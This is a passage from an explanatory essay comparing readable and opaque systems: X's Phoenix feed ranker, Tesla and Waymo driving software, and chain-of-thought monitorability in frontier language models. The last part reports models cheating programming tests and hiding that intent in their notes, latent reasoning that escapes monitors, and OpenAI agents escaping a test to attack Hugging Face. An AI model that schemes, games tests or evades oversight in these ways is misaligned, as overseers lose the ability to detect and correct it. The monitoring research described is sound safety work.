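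| Weight of each reaction | withheld | withheld | published |
| Trained network | withheld | small demonstration version | live version withheld |
| Advertising | nothing | placement of ads | placement, but not the auction |

### The rules around the network

X's claim to have removed hand-engineered features refers to Phoenix's inputs. Engineers still wrote rules for the steps before and after it. In January, ten filters removed posts before ranking, such as those from blocked accounts or with words the user had muted. Two more removed spam, violent posts and duplicate conversations afterwards. Other rules reduced the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusted the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

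The example below uses three of the weights that JOPR found, but the probabilities are invented. The first post comes from a stranger and the second from an account that the user follows.

| | Weight | Stranger's post | Points | Followed account's post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Chance of a report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
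| Sum | | | 0.077 | | 0.067 |
| After multiplying strangers' posts by 0.75 | | | 0.057 | | 0.067 |

Anyone can check that the reduction for strangers reversed the order. As with the two kettle pages, the totals are simple sums. But in the kettle example, the engineer could trace each signal back to links, words or the length of visits. Here she cannot find out why Phoenix gives one post a 10 percent chance of a like and the other 8 percent, because the answer lies in the numbers inside the network.

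Wiedemann, who works at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, worries about political bias because the source code would not show whether Phoenix had learned from users' past behaviour to favour extremist posts or conspiracy theories. Researchers could test for such a bias by running many posts through the live network and comparing the results, but X has not released that network.

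Readable rules can also mislead. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that these subscribers' audience might have grown less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could have measured the effect. The weights can also change. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more planned changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

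John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that decisions were becoming harder to see, even for X's own engineers. Those engineers can still steer the feed by adding rules around Phoenix. For example, when two users follow each other, the August code raises the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20. X can make such a correction without knowing why Phoenix made its prediction, but someone first has to notice that the feed needs it.

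### Whether outsiders can check X's claims

X's engineers can check whether the published code matches the code on its servers, but users have to take the company's word for it. PPC Land quotes a statement that the January code was "representative" of the internal model except for some optimisations. In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let third parties check it against the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would let outsiders verify what is now a credence attribute, but it would confirm only that X was running the published network, which they still couldn't read.

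Before the August release, outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This suggests that the published software works, but a network they trained may not rank posts the way the live one does.

The August release also included a tool for users who suspect that X is hiding their posts. It lets them download a file listing any labels X has attached to their account or posts in the past month. The tool is a modest form of external legibility and more useful to most people than the source code, although X at first limited it to certain accounts.

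X did not publish all this purely because of market demand. In *Auf GitHub*, Pensler interprets the August release as a response to growing criticism of misinformation and hidden influence in the feed. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems, but not to publish code. Users, who have the most interest in reading the code, mostly pay nothing, and the advertisers who do pay cannot see how the ad auction works.

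It is also unclear whether the new feed is better. The January release contained no performance tests, according to PPC Land, and Musk called the algorithm "dumb" at the time. X may have switched simply because its engineers would no longer need to design and maintain hundreds of features. Google, for example, once kept a team working continuously on a single measure of relevance.

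## Self-driving software at Tesla and Waymo

Tesla and Waymo both run driverless taxis in American cities. Both companies' early software worked in separate stages that engineers could inspect one at a time. Tesla replaced the stages with an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. Waymo also moved to large trained networks, but kept some readable information between them and added a separate check on the car's planned path.

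### One pedestrian, two kinds of software

A modular driving stack has four main stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates where everything will move, planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control operates the steering and brakes. According to *Compound AI*, an article on General Motors' engineering site, engineers can inspect and test each stage on its own.

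In this invented example, a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h) when a man steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 4 metres per second every second, it needs

12² ÷ (2 × 4) = 18 metres

to stop, which would leave 7 metres to spare. It actually stops only 1 metre from him, because it began braking half a second late and covered another 6 metres first. An engineer opens the log for the moment he appeared.

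| Stage | What the log shows | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | pedestrian, 25 m ahead, walking towards the lane | the same |
| Prediction | 10% chance that he enters the lane | about 90% |
| Planning | keep to 12 m/s | brake at 4 m/s² |
| Control | brakes off | brakes on |

The fault is in the prediction stage. The perception stage detected the pedestrian, and there was little reason for the planner to brake given the prediction that he would probably stop at the edge of the lane. The engineer can run a corrected version of the prediction stage alone, on the same recorded position and speed, and check that it now predicts that the man will cross.

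An end-to-end network's log of the same half-second contains the video and a command to keep going. The network may have failed to detect the man, or it may have detected him but treated him as likely to stop. The command would be the same either way, and the engineer can't tell which by reading the network's numbers. She can collect more recordings of people stepping out from behind vans, retrain the network and replay the scene. If the car now brakes in time, she has fixed this case without learning what was wrong, and the retraining may have changed how the car drives in other situations.

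The modular stack has a different weakness, because each stage can use only what the previous one passes on. If the perception stage records only a pedestrian's position and speed, the predictor can't take into account that he was looking at his phone. Engineers could add a field for phones, but there would always be something else to add. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

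### Tesla's change with version 12

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software in a live video. He said that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). Outsiders can't check the figure, because Tesla keeps its code secret.

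During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but didn't halt. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5 percent of human drivers come to a full stop. Musk said Tesla had trained the network to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. In a hand-written planner, an engineer could have required a full stop in a few lines of code. Tesla instead had to train the network not to copy human drivers' rolling stops, and the video showed that this hadn't entirely worked. Musk also had to intervene when the car almost ran a red light.

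Elluswamy (2025) explained the change in an October 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. He said that Tesla had used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but that it was very hard to write human judgments into code. One of his videos showed a car briefly entering the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A hand-written planner that gave a puddle a penalty of 5 and the oncoming lane a penalty of 50 would drive through every puddle, even on an empty road. An engineer could lower the oncoming-lane penalty when no other car is in sight, but would soon need further exceptions for bends, hills and fog.

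Elluswamy's other two reasons were that important information gets lost between perception and planning, as in the phone example, and that a single network takes a predictable amount of time to run, whereas branching code may take longer in some situations. He was promoting Tesla's product and chose the videos himself. His remark about debugging is more credible because it concedes an advantage of the design that Tesla abandoned.

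Tesla says that engineers can still get readable information out of the network. They can prompt it to map occupied space in three dimensions or to identify objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, and they can ask it in plain language why it made a decision. These outputs come from the network that drives the car, so they should be more informative than the separate imitation models that Rudin criticised. If the map shows empty road where the pedestrian was standing, the network probably failed to detect him.

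But Elluswamy also said that in the car only the driving commands matter and the other outputs are auxiliary. The network could put the pedestrian on the map and still not brake for him, and the map wouldn't show why.

Tesla relies heavily on replaying past mistakes. Elluswamy showed a year-old recording in which the car passed a bit too close to a pedestrian. He then showed a simulation of the same scene with a newer network, and the car began moving aside as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. Engineers can also alter a recording, for example by making another vehicle cut in front of the Tesla. Such tests can show that a new version handles a known problem better, even if nobody can say what changed inside it.

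### What Waymo keeps readable

Waymo rejects both the old modular stack and the single end-to-end network. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls the industry's early collections of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. It also warns that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the compromise. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to produce a list of objects and embeddings, which are unlabelled lists of numbers like those in Google's RankEmbed. A second, slower network, trained with Google's Gemini language model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around if a vehicle is burning beside an open lane.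 A third network uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. A separate validation layer blocks the path if it violates physical limits or traffic laws, or risks a collision.

If a Waymo car brakes late for the man behind the van, an engineer can check whether he was on the list of objects, what the third network predicted, and whether the validation layer examined the path. She can narrow the fault down much further than she could with a single network. But the prediction also depends on the embeddings, which may contain the position of his head or arms. She can't read those, so she may be able to find the network that failed without finding out why it did.

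Waymo also trains the networks together. When the third network makes a bad choice in training, the correction passes back through the other two and changes what they send forward. This avoids the main weakness of the old stack, because training determines which information about the pedestrian is useful. It also means engineers can't replace one network and assume the others will work as before.

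Waymo describes even the validation layer as AI-based, so it isn't a plain list of rules. The company says the layer uses techniques from reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it also says that the lists of objects make such checks possible. If the first network misses the pedestrian and the layer relies on the same list, the layer will miss him too.

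### Whether the designs are converging

Understanding AI argues the difference between the companies is smaller than either admits. Waymo's cars no longer run on hand-written rules, and if Waymo removed the network that lists objects, the rest would look much like Tesla's system. Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, said that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that they can train a system with several modules that way. Wayve, a British company that also promotes a single network, includes a "safety expert" component in its own diagram. GM claims the industry is converging on a mixture of the two approaches.

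Tesla can produce lists of objects much like Waymo's, but it uses them as an aid to training and debugging, whereas Waymo uses its list to plan and check the car's path. Both companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate this difference. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and Wayve may play down any modules in their systems because investors like the comparison with leading AI laboratories, and Waymo benefits if people consider its rivals' systems unsafe.

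### The crash records

The best independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo publishes its own comparison, and Tesla published figures for its supervised software in *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for approval in Europe.

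| | IIHS on Waymo | Waymo on Waymo | Tesla on its supervised software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | software | software | human driver |
| Distance | 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | 271 million miles, to June 2026 | nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 |
| Where | four urban areas | five urban areas | all types of road in North America |
| Compared with | human drivers in the same areas | human drivers in the same areas | Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features |
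| Result | 68% fewer crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes | 40–69% fewer major collisions, depending on the road |

The last column doesn't measure how well Tesla's network would drive alone, because the driver may take over before a crash. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the scene. If drivers switch the software on mostly in easy conditions, it will appear safer than it is.

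ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study and often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. Waymo's figures also depend on its estimate of unreported human crashes. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes, or 55 fewer. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58, so a few more would noticeably change the percentage.

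A fairer test would compare Waymo with Tesla's driverless taxis, but that requires mileage data, which companies don't have to publish. The IIHS could calculate Waymo's rate only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. Tesla doesn't disclose how many driverless taxis it operates, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*. Even with that data, nobody could attribute a difference to legibility alone, because Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps.

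One of Waymo's recalls suggests that readable parts don't guarantee quick repairs. Waymo updated its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, finishing in November 2025. But News' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) reports that most of the violations in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) first investigation occurred after the update. NHTSA opened a second review in November 2026 to find out why the violations had continued.

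### Why Waymo kept the readable parts

No American rule required Waymo's design. Tesla was able to put its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and Elluswamy had said it would run on the same networks as Tesla's other cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that Tesla certified the vehicle itself. The agency opened an audit of that certification the same day, but the audit covers compliance with federal vehicle standards, not whether anyone can follow the networks' decisions.

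Waymo has commercial reasons to keep its lists of objects. Engineers can simulate traffic with less computation by moving a pedestrian on a list instead of generating new camera images each time. The lists also provide clear feedback for training and let engineers test whether the first network finds everything it should. All of this is internal legibility, and Waymo keeps the benefit. Waymo has another reason to find faults early because its cars have no driver to blame for a crash.

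The validation layer is harder to explain unless Waymo expected scrutiny. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He said Waymo had published its lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios noted that Waymo would gain if regulators adopted its standards, because newer rivals would have to meet them.

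Waymo needs the trust of officials as well as passengers. Some large American cities are still reluctant to let it operate, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Suppliers seem to expect other carmakers to face similar demands. NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* advertises models with visible reasoning as a way to meet safety requirements, though this shows only what a seller thinks its customers will need.

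There is less reason to think that passengers pay for the design. The validation layer is a credence attribute, which passengers can't judge even after a ride, and they are more likely to choose a taxi by its price, waiting time and reputation. Waymo may also not keep the readable parts. Anguelov said Waymo would "take the thing that works best" and that the industry hadn't settled whether a system should have several large components or one.

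### Tesla's application in Europe

Carmakers in the European Union need approval before they sell a driver-assistance system. UN Regulation 171 limits what such a system may do while a human supervises it. Tesla told European regulators that its network plans the car's path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", and that this is incompatible with traditional regulations based on fixed rules. It applied under Article 39, an EU procedure for technology that doesn't fit existing requirements. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, says the applicant has to show at least an equivalent level of safety.

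Tesla requested five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one for highways and one for smaller roads. The other three would let it start a manoeuvre while the driver was distracted, corner harder than the rule allows, and exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

All five concern the car's behaviour, and a modular system that behaved the same way would need them too. The design does affect how engineers enforce a limit. In a hand-written planner, they can set the car's speed to the lower of the traffic's speed and the legal limit. A network that learns from human drivers will learn to speed, so engineers have to train it not to or restrict its commands from outside the network.

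Tesla has accepted tighter restrictions on its software without giving up the neural network. The software had let drivers set a speed up to 50 percent above the speed limit. Tesla cut this to 10 percent after talks with Germany, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs, used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving and checked Tesla's statistics. It also requires monthly rather than yearly safety reports. RDW judged the network mainly by its data and test results, as regulators would under the new European proposals for aircraft. The public can check less than RDW can, because some of what Tesla submitted is commercially sensitive.

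EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) reports that, according to RDW, the American and European versions run different software, so Tesla's American crash figures have limited value here. Tesla reported 793,000 miles of testing in eight European countries without a collision caused by the software. Even if those miles were typical of ordinary driving, they would rule out only a rate above about one such collision per 260,000 miles, with 95 percent confidence. By June, customers in the Netherlands had driven another 24 million kilometres without what RDW called "relevant incidents".

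EU member states could vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve the system, now named Tesla Assisted Driving, across the bloc. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the population. The European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a committee would decide behind closed doors, based on one country's approval. Sweden's transport administration wants Tesla to remove the ability to exceed speed limits, and France has raised concerns about speeding and driver attention. In TechCentral.ie's account, neither country objects that nobody can read the network.

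## Readable reasoning in frontier language models

Unlike Waymo, which deliberately kept parts of its driving software readable, companies that build large language models got some readable reasoning without planning for it. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, these companies have sold reasoning models, which write notes in ordinary words, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers trained models to write these notes because it improved the answers to hard problems in maths and programming. Engineers then found that they could sometimes catch a model cheating by reading the notes.

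The network that writes a language model's chain of thought is as unreadable as Tesla's. But the model uses the chain of thought to work out its answer, so the text is more than an after-the-fact explanation. If engineers deleted it halfway through a long calculation, the model would usually have to start again. Tesla's car, by contrast, would drive the same way if they switched off the map it can draw of its surroundings.

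### Why a model has to write things down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer builds on the results of the layers below it.

Suppose a toy transformer has three layers, each able to do one step of arithmetic. It has to start with 4, double it, add 3, double the result, subtract 5, triple that and add 1.

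| Pass | Starts from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| Second | 22 | 17 | 51 | 52 | 52 |

The problem takes six steps, so the model can't solve it in one pass. A second pass helps only if it can start from 22, but that number is in the top layer, where the lower layers can't reach it. The model therefore has to write "22" as a token, which the bottom layer then reads as new input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough series of steps in a transformer must pass through the chain of thought at some point. Real models have many more layers and can do a lot in parallel, so they can answer easy questions without writing out intermediate steps.

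This argument shows that the model needs the tokens, but not that people can understand them. A model could in principle use "apple" to mean 22. In practice, models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and mostly use words as people do. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, calls this luck. He recalls that ten years earlier, researchers expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers that nobody could read.

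The notes also omit some of what influences a model's answers. In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Korbak thinks such results overstate the problem because the questions were easy enough to answer without notes. He cites research by Google DeepMind and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which suggests that the notes become more accurate as tasks get harder.

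### Training that makes the notes less readable

Reasoning models learn to use their notes through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but not plain English. Korbak and colleagues warn that the notes could therefore drift away from plain English as companies do more of this training. Some drift has already occurred. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents. The report printed plain-language interpretations next to excerpts from the agents' notes.

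Developers can also make a model's notes a less reliable guide to its intentions by trying to improve them. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment with a model that often cheated the tests on programming tasks and stated its plans to do so in its notes. When the researchers penalised such notes during training, the model learned to leave out its intentions but kept cheating.

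A company might create this pressure for ordinary commercial reasons. If it pays for every token, it will want the notes to be short, and a model trained to write less may skip the steps a reader most needs. If customers can see the notes, the company will want them to be polite and free of legal risk. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether developers should show the notes to users. Most developers now show customers only summaries, partly to protect their models from copying.

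### Reasoning without words

The most serious threat is latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as vectors, or lists of numbers, and doesn't write them as words. One way to build it is to run the same layers several times before each token. If the toy model ran its three layers twice, it would get from 4 to 52 before writing anything, and 22 would exist only inside the network. The limit on unwritten steps is

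steps in sequence between tokens ≤ layers × loops

or 3 × 2 = 6 here. With ten loops it would be 30.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model of this kind in 2025, with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Its first layers turn the text into vectors. A middle group of layers then runs repeatedly, each time taking in its own last result and the original text, and the final layers choose the next token. Users can set the number of loops without retraining. On reasoning tests, extra loops kept improving the model's scores, in some cases until it was doing as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. It needed far less memory than a model of that size.

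But when Wenquan Lu and colleagues gave the same model arithmetic and school maths problems later that year, extra loops without written steps brought only marginal gains. The model did much better when it wrote its steps out.

Shibo Hao and colleagues compared written and latent reasoning more directly in a paper first published in December 2024. In their design, called Coconut, the model feeds the top layer's vector back into the bottom layer as the next input instead of turning it into a word. During training, they began with written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time.

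| Test | Method | Correct answers | Tokens and vectors produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | written steps | 42.9% | 25 |
| School maths | vectors | 34.1% | 8 |
| School maths | neither | 16.5% | 2 |
| Logic puzzles that need planning | written steps | 77.5% | 49 |
| Logic puzzles that need planning | vectors | 97.0% | 14 |
| Logic puzzles that need planning | neither | 76.7% | 8 |

Replacing written reasoning with vectors cut the output by about two thirds or more in both tests. Accuracy fell by nearly nine percentage points in maths but rose by almost twenty on the puzzles, where vectors probably helped because they can keep several possible next steps open, while a written word commits the model to one. The experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so it is weak evidence of how a large model would perform. Training was also harder to speed up, because a transformer can learn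 from every word of a written solution at once but has to compute each vector before it can start on the next.

By late 2026, a commercial model could do much more without writing out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

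Loops may not account for all of that jump. Following a report in The Information, Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used them in part of Astra, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), a team at OpenAI including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that some changes in architecture help models reason without notes, but so does getting better at predicting text. If so, a ban on loops would slow the decline of written reasoning but not stop it.

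### How to measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does. The reader is usually another AI model, because no company could pay people to read every chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, presents the most systematic way of measuring monitorability, using 13 evaluations of three types.

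In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the model's notes that the change affected the answer. A process test uses problems with only a few possible routes to the answer, and the monitor must identify which one the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must judge whether the result has some property, for example whether a program only appears to solve the task.

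A monitor could catch every cheat by flagging everything, so the score has to count false alarms too:

score = share of real cases flagged × share of harmless cases left alone

A monitor that flags 80 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest answers scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitors that could read the notes did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer notes generally made a model easier to monitor. The researchers could also improve the score afterwards by asking the model a follow-up question and showing the monitor the notes it wrote while answering. Reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to make models much harder to monitor, which counts against the first of Korbak's worries. The later OpenAI study is less reassuring because it found that reinforcement learning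 and training on text written by other models can both make a model better at controlling what appears in its notes.

OpenAI chose the tasks for these tests itself, and ran the tests on its own models and other companies'. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes an independent method. An agent works on one of six software tasks, which would take a person between 2 minutes and 4 hours, and in some runs it also pursues a second task that the monitor should catch. METR sets the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5 percent of the runs without a second task. This makes monitors comparable, because none can look better merely by flagging more runs.

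### The price of a more monitorable model

Guan and colleagues also came close to directly measuring how much extra computation legibility requires. A small model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes do as well on a task as a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but usually needs more computation in total. The researchers called this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

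Here is an invented example. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 30 billion |
| Tokens written | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Parameters × tokens | 150 trillion | 240 trillion |
| Tokens per second | 100 | 200 |
| Customer waits | 15 seconds | 40 seconds |

The readable option uses 60 percent more computation, and the customer waits nearly three times as long. The Russian business magazine Инк points out that the extra expense and delay matter to a company that handles millions of requests. A bank that asks for one careful analysis a day would hardly notice them.

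A company can make this trade only for tasks the smaller model can do. No smaller model can match the company's most capable one, however long its notes, and the most capable model's mistakes could do the most harm.

### What developers do voluntarily

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended four norms in January 2026. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Forum asks developers to publish tests of monitorability and to use the scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. It also asks them, "all else equal", not to train a model's written reasoning to look nice, and to prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning until researchers have other ways to see as much of what happens inside a model.

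The phrase "all else equal" excludes the cases where a company would be tempted to give up readable reasoning. The Forum's example is a change that a developer might turn down because it would make a model slightly more capable but its notes much less readable. The Forum doesn't say what to do about a change that makes the model much more capable or halves its running cost.

The norm against training the notes is the easiest to follow. A developer can reward the model using a grader that sees only the final answer or action. This protection is imperfect because the same network writes the notes and the answer, so training the answer to sound agreeable can also change the notes. Korbak and colleagues also see a possible reason to break the norm, since correcting a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer, and that could be worth some loss of monitorability.

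With GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI began to report how well its models can control their written reasoning, for example by keeping the word "chromosome" out of it while answering a genetics question. A low score is good, because a model that can't leave out a word on request probably can't hide a plan there either. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions 0.3 percent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported higher scores for newer models.

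Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring to work and propose something to disclose for each. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed as of mid-October 2026, and all three got the same marks.

| Condition | What to disclose | All three companies |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes notes and needs them | Outside access to the full notes and relevant details of the architecture | partial |
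| People can read the notes | A readability score from 0 to 4 | partial |
| The notes match the model's reasoning | Several tests, since no single one finds every mismatch | partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share it misses | partial |
| The notes add to what actions reveal | Results with and without the notes | full |

Davies and Bearman assigned the marks using their own judgment, and "partial" covers anything from a summary in a research paper to detailed results for a single kind of task. The companies also use different definitions and private tests, so a buyer couldn't use the figures to choose the most monitorable model. In an earlier version from July, Davies and Oliver Guest asked only for outside access to the notes in the first row. Davies and Bearman also ask for details of the architecture, because a looped model can still write notes while depending on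 them less.

Outsiders can rarely check the results. METR has read full notes from several developers under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind says it may grant similar access. But Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process its models' full notes only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Monitorability remains a credence attribute for most customers, who cannot verify it even after using a model.

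### How the norms have held up

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, and released it anyway.

People disagree about whether this broke a norm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about loops was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and he and colleagues said the company had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. Both sides could be right under the Forum's wording, which says developers should prefer architectures that need written reasoning. OpenAI can argue that Astra still needs it for long enough tasks, or that other advantages outweighed the loss.

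Pachocki also made a stronger commitment at the launch. According to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, he said OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a certain level" and would stop scaling until it regained confidence. He gave no figure for that level, so outsiders cannot tell when the company would have to stop.

Others have tried to make such promises easier to check. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence of how monitorability varies with architecture and training. According to Davies and Bearman, it includes reporting the longest computation a model can do without readable steps (six steps for the looped toy model). Contributors to a forum discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, debated whether companies should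 promise a minimum test score or a limit on architecture. One argued for both, saying that test scores alone would make models look safer than they are.

A voluntary norm also depends on employees who are willing to object when their company drifts from it. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been raising concerns about keeping models legible. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account. Either way, the firings may make other employees more reluctant to raise concerns.

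### Whether a developer gains by keeping the notes readable

The best commercial reason to keep the notes is that developers use them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators worked out what happened largely by reading the agents' notes. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. When it replayed the July records through the new system, the first alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September the system flagged another escape within 15 minutes.

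OpenAI tested its own monitoring system on an incident it already understood. Besides reading the agents' notes, the system looks for patterns in the network's internal activity and reviews what the agents do. A British test that Exame describes suggests that the notes can make violations harder to catch. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as monitor, missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only the actions, and 51 percent when also given the full notes. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or an explanation. A plausible justification in the notes may have led the monitor to classify a suspicious action as harmless.

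Developers keep most of the benefit of finding faults in training, much as Fortran's first customers did, but they share the benefit of preventing an attack with companies like Hugging Face, which would otherwise suffer part of the damage. Monitoring can catch a fault only after the model has shown it, while a cheaper model saves money on every request. Kahn reports that loops can reduce the computation needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses are complaining about the price of the best models.

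Customers can measure that saving, but few can measure how much harder the model becomes to monitor. Davies and Bearman describe the resulting coordination problem, in which most leading developers seem to value readable notes, but each may hesitate to pay for them unless it knows its competitors will too. Shared disclosure would help only if developers, customers or regulators acted on it. OpenAI went ahead with releasing Astra despite much criticism, including from a US senator.

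Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. A developer can give up written reasoning gradually, going from one loop to two, checking that its monitors still work about as well, and later going to four. Each step might pass the Forum's test of a small loss for a worthwhile gain, even if the company would never have agreed to the combined loss.

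Competitors had not clearly followed by October 2026. Google DeepMind said its new Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning notes were still legible and that, after adjusting for their length, the model was no better at controlling them than Gemini 3.1 Pro. No company has confirmed selling a model that does all its reasoning in vectors. In the published experiments, small latent models did worse at maths than models that wrote out their steps, which gives developers a reason to keep some text unless a large latent model does better.

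## Why AI developers keep their systems opaque

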